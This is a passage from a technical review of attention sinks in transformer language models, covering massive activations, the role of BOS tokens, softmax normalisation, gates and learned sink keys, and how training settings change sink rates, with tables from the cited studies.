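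Length is unlikely to be the signal, however. The lengths at the first two positions differ by only about 6%, and in Li and colleagues' control test, greater length alone did not create a sink. The formula also doesn't support the claim about direction. Averaging cancels the token-specific parts and leaves the shared part, so the later tokens' outputs, rather than the first token's, should point the same way. In the example above, the cosine with the shared direction is 0.5 for the first token and about 0.98 for the average over 64 tokens. The formula therefore better fits Li and colleagues' account, in which the first token stands out because it keeps its token-specific part.

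Averaging still cannot explain why tens of thousands of different first tokens all trigger the same amplifier. The cause must be in the learned weights, most plausibly in the fixed matrix that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe. Peng and colleagues found some evidence of a step that brings different first tokens together in Llama 3.1 8B. Once they subtracted the output of one attention head in the first layer, the first-position vectors already formed a cluster at that layer's feed-forward block, before the strong amplification began.

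Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, focus more on where the amplification happens than on what triggers it. They locate it in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. There, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block lengthens the first token's vector much more than the other tokens' vectors, because the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large learned scales. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplification. Afterward, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction across inputs. This cannot simply reflect a fixed first embedding, because Qwen3-4B has no BOS token.

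They conclude that sinks are a consequence of this layer rather than of the softmax. Their evidence supports the claim about massive activations better than the one about sinks, because their own attention maps already show a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block. They attribute that sink to a rigid direction already present in the residual stream before the amplification. Yang and Song also found that a sink can form before the extreme value does. The amplification doesn't always happen in a single layer either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two blocks that add massive values in Qwen2.5 7B, in layers 4 and 5.

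The softmax and massive activation explanations are compatible. The softmax creates the need for a sink, and the massive activation helps explain why the first token becomes one. Massive activations commonly lead to sinks, but sinks can also form without them.

Shi and colleagues showed that the trained model depends on the first token's input to attention. They zeroed the coordinates of this input with the largest RMSNorm scales from layer 7 on, which weakened the sink without removing it. Accuracy on several benchmarks rose slightly when they zeroed 10% of the coordinates. When they zeroed all of them in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, fell from 54% to 28%, which is close to guessing.

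### Position or BOS

In many models, the first token is always BOS, so a sink there could come from the position or from BOS's own embedding. Peng and colleagues separated the two by removing BOS when they ran the models, without retraining them. They computed the sink rate over all layers and again without the first two:

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | From layer 3, with BOS | From layer 3, without BOS |
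|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) matters only in the first two layers. It lets heads recognise the sink token by its embedding from the start. If BOS is removed, the model needs two layers to produce the massive activation from position alone, after which the sink is as common as before. The overall sink rate doesn't show that the loss is confined to these early layers. By that measure, the loss looks largest in the 1-billion-parameter model, partly because two layers are a larger share of its depth.

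Mistral-7B-v0.3 depends almost entirely on BOS for its sink. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention. They argue that BOS falls outside the window in long training texts, so the model never learns a sink based on position. But Gu and colleagues also describe Mistral-7B as a window-attention model, and the version they tested, v0.1, kept a strong sink on random tokens without BOS. The two versions evidently learned different sinks, and sliding-window attention alone doesn't explain the difference.

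Removing BOS also changed the models' loss on passages of up to 64 tokens (lower loss means better prediction). For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. For Mistral, it fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, although the sink had almost disappeared. The sink therefore wasn't necessary for Mistral to predict text well, at least in passages this short.

### A text made of one repeated token

The sink in Mistral-7B disappears when the text is one token repeated 64 times. Gu and colleagues found the same in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but not in GPT2-XL.

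Llama and Mistral use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but does not change the values or the residual stream. If the input is one token repeated 64 times, all 64 copies therefore start with the same vector and have the same value. Attention weights add up to one, so the weighted average is that same value, however the head distributes its attention. Every copy gets the same update at each layer, so their vectors stay identical through the last layer. All 64 then have the massive activation that normally appears at the first token, and none has an advantage as a sink.

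Without any position encoding, token $t$ would give exactly $1/t$ of its attention to each token up to and including itself. Rotation can still make some scores higher than others, but Gu and colleagues prove that no token can receive more than

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

where $\xi$ is an upper limit on the product of the query's and key's lengths. This share approaches zero as the text gets longer.

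The test shows that massive activations are not enough to create a sink. A sink requires one token to differ from the rest, and here every token is equally extreme. The test also refines the explanation based on self-attention. Most of the repeated tokens attend to others, but they still develop massive activations because mixing identical vectors leaves them unchanged. Li and colleagues likewise note that, in their own account, averaging reduces variation only when the tokens differ.

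Peng and colleagues tried a milder version by repeating only the first token, up to eight times, before ordinary text. In Llama 3.2 1B, eight copies of BOS raised the loss on the rest of the text from 3.22 to 3.92. Eight copies of the first ordinary word, without BOS, raised it from 3.32 to 3.66. They infer that a sink based on position is more robust than one based on BOS.

### How GPT-2 reaches the same result differently

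GPT2-XL keeps its sink in the repeated-token text because of the learned vector it adds at the first position. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping that vector with the one for the fifth position. The sink rate at the first token fell from 62% to 1%, and the fifth token became a sink in 58% of heads.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* works out how this happens in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Its heads add a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors of two tokens, the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is, before scaling,

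$$(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K) \;+\; b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K) \;+\; \text{terms that are the same for every } j$$

Terms that are the same for every $j$ cancel in the softmax. The first term depends on both tokens, while the middle term depends only on token $j$ and so shifts that token's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. In most of the deeper layers, the middle term is far larger for the first token than for any other.

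The first token becomes a sink because the first layer's feed-forward block gives the vector at that position extreme values in three of the model's 768 coordinates. The key matrices of later layers map these coordinates to a direction that matches the query bias. Every query contains that bias and therefore matches the first token's key.

The study then disabled parts of this circuit in the trained model, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each from film reviews, arithmetic problems and computer code. It measured how much attention the second half of each text gave to the first position, averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11:

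| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25% |
| First position's vector replaced by the second's | 2% |
| Processed signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 4% |
| Unprocessed position vectors swapped at the same point | 56% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56% |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 28% |
| Key weights for the three extreme coordinates set to zero | 37% |
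| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 56% |

The most informative comparison is between the two swaps. Later layers respond to the position signal only after the first feed-forward block transforms it. The token's own embedding has no effect, so GPT-2's sink depends on position alone. However, the circuit explains only part of the sink, because almost half of the attention to the first position remains without the query biases.

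Other models have sinks without these parts, which is why the GPT-2 study concludes that the mechanism differs between designs. Many designs omit the query bias, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in a small model they trained without position encoding.

The circuits in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B may still work in a similar way. In GPT-2, the query bias adds the same vector to every query, and that vector matches a nearly constant key. Llama 2 7B has no query bias, but Li and colleagues found something comparable in its third layer, where the first sinks appear. In some heads, the first token's key lines up with the main direction of the query matrix, the one along which the matrix produces its longest queries, and almost every token's query has a positive dot product with that key. A shared direction in the query matrix could thus have the same effect as GPT-2's bias.

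Disabling a component of a trained model shows that this particular model relies on it. A model trained without the component might still develop a sink in some other way, and only retraining can test that.

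## Which architectural parts the sink depends on

Two research groups trained the same language model many times, changing a different component each time. Sinks still formed after every change to position encoding, the feed-forward block and normalisation. They almost disappeared when attention weights no longer had to sum to one, and when heads had gates that responded to the input.

Gu and colleagues used small Llama-style models with 10 layers, 8 heads per layer, and about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. They trained each model for about four passes over 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. The unmodified model had a sink rate of 18.2% and a loss of 3.73 on held-out web text. They repeated their most important comparison with 1-billion-parameter models.

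Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Their unmodified model has a perplexity of 10.1, a sink rate of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. Small differences in sink rate between designs mean little, because changing only the learning rate moves this model's rate between 19% and 52%.

### Position encoding and the feed-forward block

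Sinks usually form at the first position, so position encoding is an obvious suspect. Gu and colleagues tried five encodings and a model with none:

| Position encoding | How it works | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Rotary (baseline) | Rotates queries and keys | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| ALiBi | Lowers scores with distance | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Absolute | Adds a fixed vector to each token | 32.7% | 3.74 |
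| Learned | Adds a learned vector to each token | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Relative | Adds a distance term to scores | 35.5% | 5.45 |

The model with relative positional encoding trained poorly, so its figure is weak evidence. The other models reached similar losses, and all of them have a sink. Even without any positional encoding, the causal mask distinguishes the first token from the rest.

The two position encodings that add a vector to each token produced sinks in about a third of heads, compared with about a fifth for rotary, ALiBi and no encoding. The reason may be that, as in GPT-2, the added vector marks the first position directly, so the model can identify the first token without relying on the attention pattern. The training runs don't test this explanation.

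The feed-forward block is a suspect because it produces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B. The design of that block, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, is called SwiGLU. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with an older two-layer design (GeLU), with a single linear layer, and with additional attention layers:

| Block | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
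|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

All three replacements have higher sink rates than the baseline. The attention-only model is hard to compare because its rate covers twice as many attention layers, but the sink rates for GeLU and SwiGLU differ by 23 points at the same perplexity. A model can evidently have many more sink heads without predicting text any better.

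A single linear layer cannot multiply a vector by itself, so it has no equivalent of SwiGLU's sudden amplification. Large values still appeared in the linear and attention-only models, but they built up gradually over many layers and stayed below 700. SwiGLU therefore affects how quickly the values grow and how large they get, but a sink forms with or without it.

### Normalisation around the blocks

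In a pre-norm model, normalisation turns a massive activation into a nearly constant input for the attention block. If sinks required this step, changing the normalisation should remove them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried three alternatives:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
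| Sandwich, input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, so a block can no longer add an unusually long vector to the residual stream. If the vector has 4,096 coordinates, the block can add at most 64 to any coordinate, unless the learned scale enlarges it. A value of 520 must then come from several blocks or a large learned scale.

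The second variant normalises the input only for queries and keys, and its largest activation fell to 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that a model produces massive activations mainly to influence its queries and keys. The drop may have another cause. If the value vectors come from unnormalised input, an extreme coordinate would also lengthen the first token's value vector and disrupt the no-op, so training may suppress extreme coordinates in this design.

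DynamicTanh drops the division by the vector's length and applies an S-shaped function to each coordinate separately. RMSNorm reduces the vector (1, −1, 1,002, 0.5) to little more than its third coordinate, but the plain tanh function preserves the others, giving (0.76, −0.76, 1, 0.46). A massive activation can no longer make different tokens look alike, and the model didn't develop one. Its first token still became a sink, in more heads than before, but the study doesn't identify how.

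Gu and colleagues found the same separation in a small post-norm model. Its sink rate was 13.5%, and the extreme values appeared just before each normalisation step but not in the block's final output.

### Attention weights that must sum to one

In the small models, the division at the end of the softmax had the strongest effect on the sink. To test this division separately from the exponential function, Gu and colleagues also trained two versions of sigmoid attention, one that divides the weights by their sum and one that doesn't. They ran a further test with a second function, ELU plus one. The sink rates for the undivided versions were calculated from proxy scores.

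| Attention weights | Sum to one | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (baseline) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, undivided | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one, undivided | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether they divide each attention weight by the sum of the weights, and only the one that divides has a sink. Without the division, a head can add almost nothing to the output by giving every token a low score. If 64 tokens each score −8, their sigmoid weights add up to about 0.02. With the division, the weights always add up to one, so the head has to put the surplus attention on some token.

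Attention weights that sum to one may not produce a sink if they can be negative, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. One of the small models allowed negative weights and divided them by their total whenever that total exceeded one. Its sink rate was 0.2%, but its loss was worse, at 3.85.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5%. The massive activations also disappeared, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The effect isn't limited to models with 60 million parameters. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks come "at least partially" from the dependence between attention weights.

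### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

These experiments show that softmax models develop sinks, but there might be a solution without one that training didn't find. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that no such solution exists for a certain task. The task imitates heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which act on a particular token and otherwise do nothing.

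Each text begins with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in BOS, which has none.

The main theorem covers a single attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the head gives BOS at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention at every non-trigger position. The error here is the worst error over all texts and positions. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

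1. Suppose the error is tiny, but at some non-trigger position the head gives a fixed share of its attention to tokens other than BOS. The output there must be zero, so the value matrix has to map those tokens almost to zero.
2. This applies to a whole range of possible tokens. The range includes two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content coordinate and agree in the others.
3. Now take two short texts, one with BOS, $z$ and the trigger, the other with BOS, $z'$ and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z-z')/2$.
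4. The model's outputs cannot differ in this way. BOS, $z$ and $z'$ contribute almost nothing, which leaves only multiples of the trigger's own value vector. The proof chooses the coordinate in which $z$ and $z'$ differ so that no such multiple can make up the difference.

The value matrix would have to map a token to zero at one position and preserve the same token's content at another. BOS has no content to preserve, so its value can safely be zero.

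Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that solves the task exactly without attending to BOS at non-trigger positions. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. In tests of small trained models on texts of 16 tokens, softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there.

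The argument extends to any attention whose weights always add up to at least some positive constant, as long as adding a token never raises another token's weight. Sigmoid attention with its weights divided by their sum meets both conditions, which fits the 30% sink rate that Gu and colleagues measured for it.

The result is much weaker for realistic models. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. It also covers only layers made of attention alone, without feed-forward blocks.

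The guarantee also doesn't hold for layers with several heads. One head could average the tokens after BOS at every position, while a second subtracts that average everywhere except at the trigger, where it attends to BOS and contributes nothing. Together they would solve the task, and neither would attend to BOS at an ordinary position. The models that Ran-Milo trained didn't learn this solution. Every head had a sink in a model with two layers and two heads per layer, while a model with four layers and four heads per layer had at least one head without a sink.

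Ordinary text prediction may also tolerate a head that adds a little noise when it should do nothing. For instance, removing BOS nearly eliminates the sink in Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the model then predicts short passages slightly better. The proof shows that a softmax model can need a sink, but not how often language requires one.

### Built-in places for surplus attention

If a head needs somewhere to put surplus attention, a place designed for the purpose should relieve the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this in their small models with four additions. One was a learned token in front of every text, which Xiao and colleagues had proposed. The others gave each head a learned key, a learned value or both:

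| Addition | Sink rate at the addition | Sink rate at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | | 17.5% | 3.73 |

Every addition that included a key took over the sink, while a learned value alone changed almost nothing. To test whether the new key served as a no-op, which heads could attend to without changing their output, the researchers gave it a fixed value vector of increasing length. At length 0, 73% of heads used the new key as a sink. This fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, while the share using the first token rose to 26%. Heads shifted back toward the first token once attending to the new key added something to their output.

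Massive activations disappeared in the models with a learned key in each head, but not in the one with a learned token. That token still passes through every layer, and each layer has to compute a suitable key from the token's vector, as it does for an ordinary first token. A learned key is a parameter, so it doesn't have to be computed from a token's vector.

The rise from 18% to about 73% means that far more heads in this small model use a sink when one is provided than when the model has to create it. A low sink rate in a small model may therefore reflect the difficulty of creating a sink more than a lack of need for one.

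GPT-OSS goes further and replaces the learned key with a single learned number $s$ per head. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that both this number and an ordinary sink work like a gate. If the sink's value is zero, a head's output is

$$o_i = g_i \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = 1 - \alpha_{i,\text{sink}}$$

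where the weights $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ are the attention to all other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The factor $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the head contributes. For GPT-OSS, it equals

$$g_i = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}} - s\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $z_{il}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $l$. Suppose that $s$ is 5.5 and 64 tokens all score 0. Then $g_i$ is 0.21, and the head contributes little. If one of those tokens scores 8 instead, $g_i$ rises to 0.93. The learned number is the same in both cases, but the gate opens when a relevant token appears.

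With an ordinary sink, the first token's score takes the place of $s$. The formula is exact only if the first token's value is zero. Fu and colleagues set that value to zero in trained models to check how much this matters, and performance hardly changed.

### Gates on the output of attention

A gate can also be a separate part of the model. Qiu and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2025. It multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector $x_i$:

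$$\tilde{o}_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot o_i$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports experiments in which this gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied both what the gate depends on and how finely it acts:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
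| Current vector, one factor per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector, one factor per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector, one factor for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned constant per coordinate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Learned constant per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Learned constant for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
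| Token's embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The fall from 46.0% to 4.5% is in the share of sink heads, while the similar figures from Qiu and colleagues measure the share of attention.

A gate that is a learned constant doesn't remove the sinks because it scales a head equally in every text. A head that should act on one token in ten needs a factor that changes from token to token. The constant $s$ in GPT-OSS does work, because the contribution of a GPT-OSS head still depends on the scores of the tokens. A gate based on the token's embedding varies with the word but not with the context, and it removes only about a third of the sinks. The gate also has to act on each head separately, since a single factor for the whole layer can't turn off one head without turning off the others.

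*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* also examines a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their attention outputs vary together along a few directions. After all coordinates were put on the same scale, the gate kept 74% of the variance in directions closely tied to the sink and 95% in directions that weren't. Without the rescaling, the gate removed about 95% from both groups, so its stronger effect on sink directions concerns the pattern of variance across tokens more than the total amount.

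A gate changes training as well. For a sink at the first token, the gradient that reaches its value vector is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_1} = \sum_i \alpha_{i1}\, \Gamma_i\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{o}_i}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\Gamma_i$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the gate's factors for token $i$. Without a gate, a strong sink collects gradients from almost every later token. A nearly closed gate blocks most of them. Earlier work cited in the study interprets massive activations as the model's response to this concentrated gradient, which would explain why gates reduce them too.

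Gates have weakened sinks in a model with the Pythia-410M design and in one with 7 billion parameters, so the effect isn't confined to small models. Because the two experiments use different training text and measures, they don't show whether a gate is equally effective at every size.

Adding a gate doesn't make inactive heads useful. Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, using ordinary attention, built-in sinks or gates. In every combination of size and attention type, the heads' contributions became more uneven as training progressed and then levelled off. Contributions were also uneven in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the gated Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, where some heads contribute consistently and many others hardly at all. So the sink is one way for a head to be inactive, and heads remain inactive when the architecture has another way to do it.

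*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks from "broadcast" sinks in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Broadcast sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and add the same information to many tokens. Gates eliminated the detected no-op sinks but increased the broadcast sinks. The short value vectors at the first token suggest that language models mostly have the no-op kind, but we can't tell from a lower sink rate in a gated language model which kind remains.

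Several released models use one of these designs. Fu and colleagues list Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen 2 and 3 as models with ordinary attention, GPT-OSS as one with built-in sinks, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models with gates. A small Qwen3 model and a large Qwen3.5 model therefore differ both in size and in the architectural part that most affects sinks, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size.

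### Models with little or no softmax attention

Mamba, a state-space model, has no softmax at all. It reads a text token by token and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Its output for token $l$ is still a weighted sum over earlier tokens, in which coordinate $d$ of token $j$ has the weight

$$A_{d,lj} = (x_l^{\top} S x_j)\,\Delta_d(x_j)\,\exp\Big(-a_d \sum_{k=j+1}^{l} \Delta_d(x_k)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is a learned matrix, $a_d$ is a positive decay rate and $\Delta_d$ is a positive step size that depends on the token. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, and the exponential factor reduces the influence of distant tokens. If sinks come from weights that must sum to one, Mamba shouldn't have them, and Ran-Milo notes that Mamba-based models don't show any.

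By contrast, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) prove in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* that, when depth is treated as continuous, the vectors of later tokens almost always converge on the direction of the first token's vector or its opposite. The simplest version of the proof assumes that all layers share the same weights, that all coordinates share one step size and decay rate, and that $S$ is symmetric with $x_1^{\top} S x_1 > 0$. They also report that in the trained model Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increases with depth and dominates the later layers.

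The two claims may concern different things, because a no-op leaves a token's vector unchanged, whereas attraction makes tokens more alike. Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent this kind of mixing. Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar attraction for causal attention. The order in which a model reads tokens can therefore give the first token special influence even without a softmax, but this doesn't show that Mamba uses that token as a place for surplus attention.

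Hybrid models offer a cleaner comparison because they combine layers with and without softmax. Most of their layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary as Mamba does, and one layer in every few uses full softmax attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied five kinds of linear attention in models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In models with one full-attention layer in every 12, they tracked the token that received the most attention. In at least 99.4% of cases, its largest activation within a stretch of linear layers came immediately before the next full-attention layer.

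They then trained 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The peak moved with the layer, so its location depends on where the softmax is, not on a particular depth. With more full-attention layers, the massive values also fell less between peaks. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, the values in the linear layers between two peaks averaged 18% of the peak height when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. With full attention in every layer, the peaks merge into the long plateau of an ordinary transformer.

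Gates on the full-attention layers made these peaks much smaller but did not remove them. The models also depend on the extreme values. Setting the four largest coordinates to zero at the input of each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to normal operation.

The same arrangement appears in 12 released models with between 1.2 and 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 models that have gates. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the massive values follow the placement of the full-attention layers at every size tested, while their magnitude varies with no steady trend as the models grow. These are measurements of activations, so they don't show whether the share of sink heads is equally independent of model size.

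## How training changes the sink at fixed size and design

A model's sink rate can more than triple without any change to its architecture or parameter count. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, the sink rate ranged from 19% to 63%, depending on the learning rate, the amount of training text and other settings. The training text also affects which token becomes the sink.

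### When the sink appears

Gu and colleagues followed their 60-million-parameter model through 20,000 training steps of about 1 million tokens each. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens, and became stronger as training continued.

Training on that many tokens isn't enough to produce a sink if most of them are repeats. Gu and colleagues cut the training text in stages from 5 billion tokens to 50 million but kept the number of steps the same, so the model trained on the smallest set about 400 times. With less text, the sink disappeared. These models also overfitted, meaning they fit their training text too closely to predict new text well, but Gu and colleagues report that this was not why the sink disappeared.

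Further training to follow instructions changes the sink little. The chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B have sink rates within one percentage point of the original models. The exception is Mistral-7B, whose rate falls from 97% to 88%.

### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one training setting at a time from a baseline with a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 and 100 billion training tokens. The learning rate sets the size of each update and normally falls during training. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. $\beta_2$ controls how far back the optimizer, AdamW, averages squared gradients when it scales its updates.

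| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
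| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

They conclude that the sink rate is a robust indicator of how well the optimisation is going. Some of the table fits this, since learning rates that are too low or too high reduce the sink rate and training on twice as much text raises it. But three models with the same perplexity, 10.7, have sink rates of 21%, 32% and 57%. The model at 57% has a higher sink rate than the baseline but predicts text worse. A high sink rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is well trained.

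All the learning-rate runs used the same amount of text, so the models with low rates may have had weaker sinks only because they had learned less by the end. Gu and colleagues tested this in their small models by training those with low learning rates for more steps. The sinks were still weaker, so the learning rate seems to matter beyond its effect on how fast a model learns. Changing the batch size alone had no effect on the sinks.

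Gu and colleagues also varied weight decay over a much wider range:

| Weight decay | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (baseline) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 5.24 |

A weight decay of 0.5 more than doubles the baseline sink rate and slightly worsens the loss. A weight decay of 2 or more prevents the model from learning properly, and the sink fades. The two studies' results are consistent where they overlap. Removing the usual weight decay of 0.1 lowers the sink rate from 18% to 15% at 60 million parameters and from 46% to 34% at 7 billion.

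Massive activations can change in the opposite direction to the sink rate. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter model more than tripled while the sink rate fell. With twice as much text, it halved while the sink rate rose. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the first case to normalisation, since making a few coordinates larger barely changes the input to attention once they dominate the normalised vector. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by Guo and colleagues on very simple transformers, in which replacing the optimizer Adam with plain gradient descent (SGD) eliminated massive activations but left the sink.

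### Which token becomes the sink

Developers usually join their training documents into one long text and cut it into chunks of equal length. The first token of a chunk can therefore be any word from the middle of a document. Gu and colleagues replaced the first tokens of every chunk with random ones and trained a new model each time:

| Random tokens in each chunk | Sink rate at the first token | Sink rate at the second token |
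|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | |
| First | 27.0% | |
| Second | 21.0% | |
| First and second | 2.0% | 14.1% |

A random first token makes a stronger sink than a real one, even though it carries no information about the text that follows. This fits the view that a sink needs no content. When the first two tokens are both random, the sink moves to the second, for reasons that remain unclear. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the first token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself. The first token still attends only to itself here, but the sink forms on the second, which can attend to both. With more random tokens, the sink tended to disappear.

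A sink also forms at any position that consistently holds the same token. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in the second or third position of every chunk, the sink always moved to it.

The training objective can also change where the sink forms. A language model normally learns to predict every token except the first, which has nothing before it. Gu and colleagues trained a model to take the first five tokens as given and predict only the later ones, and changed the attention mask to match. Each text still had a single sink, but it could be any of the first five tokens, and the massive activation appeared at the same token.

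### Where BOS stands in training

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the placement of BOS matters. They trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in chunks of 2,048. In some models, tokens could attend to everything earlier in the chunk, including unrelated documents. In others, a mask restricted attention to the token's own document. They also varied BOS, which was either absent, at the start of every document, or at the start of every chunk, where all tokens in the chunk could attend to it whatever the mask. They then tested the models with and without BOS:

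| Attention in training | BOS in training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Across documents | Every chunk | 90.8% | 0.1% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Within documents | None | | 28.2% | | 2.67 |
| Within documents | Every document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Within documents | Every chunk | 90.6% | 0.0% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

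The test for the first row used the end-of-document marker instead of BOS. The test texts had between 512 and 2,048 tokens, so these rates are not comparable with those Gu and colleagues measured on 64 tokens.

When attention stays within documents, a model trained without BOS has a sink rate of 28%, and one trained with BOS at the start of every chunk has a rate of 91%. Both have a loss of 2.67, so the format of the training text can triple the sink rate without changing how well the model predicts text.

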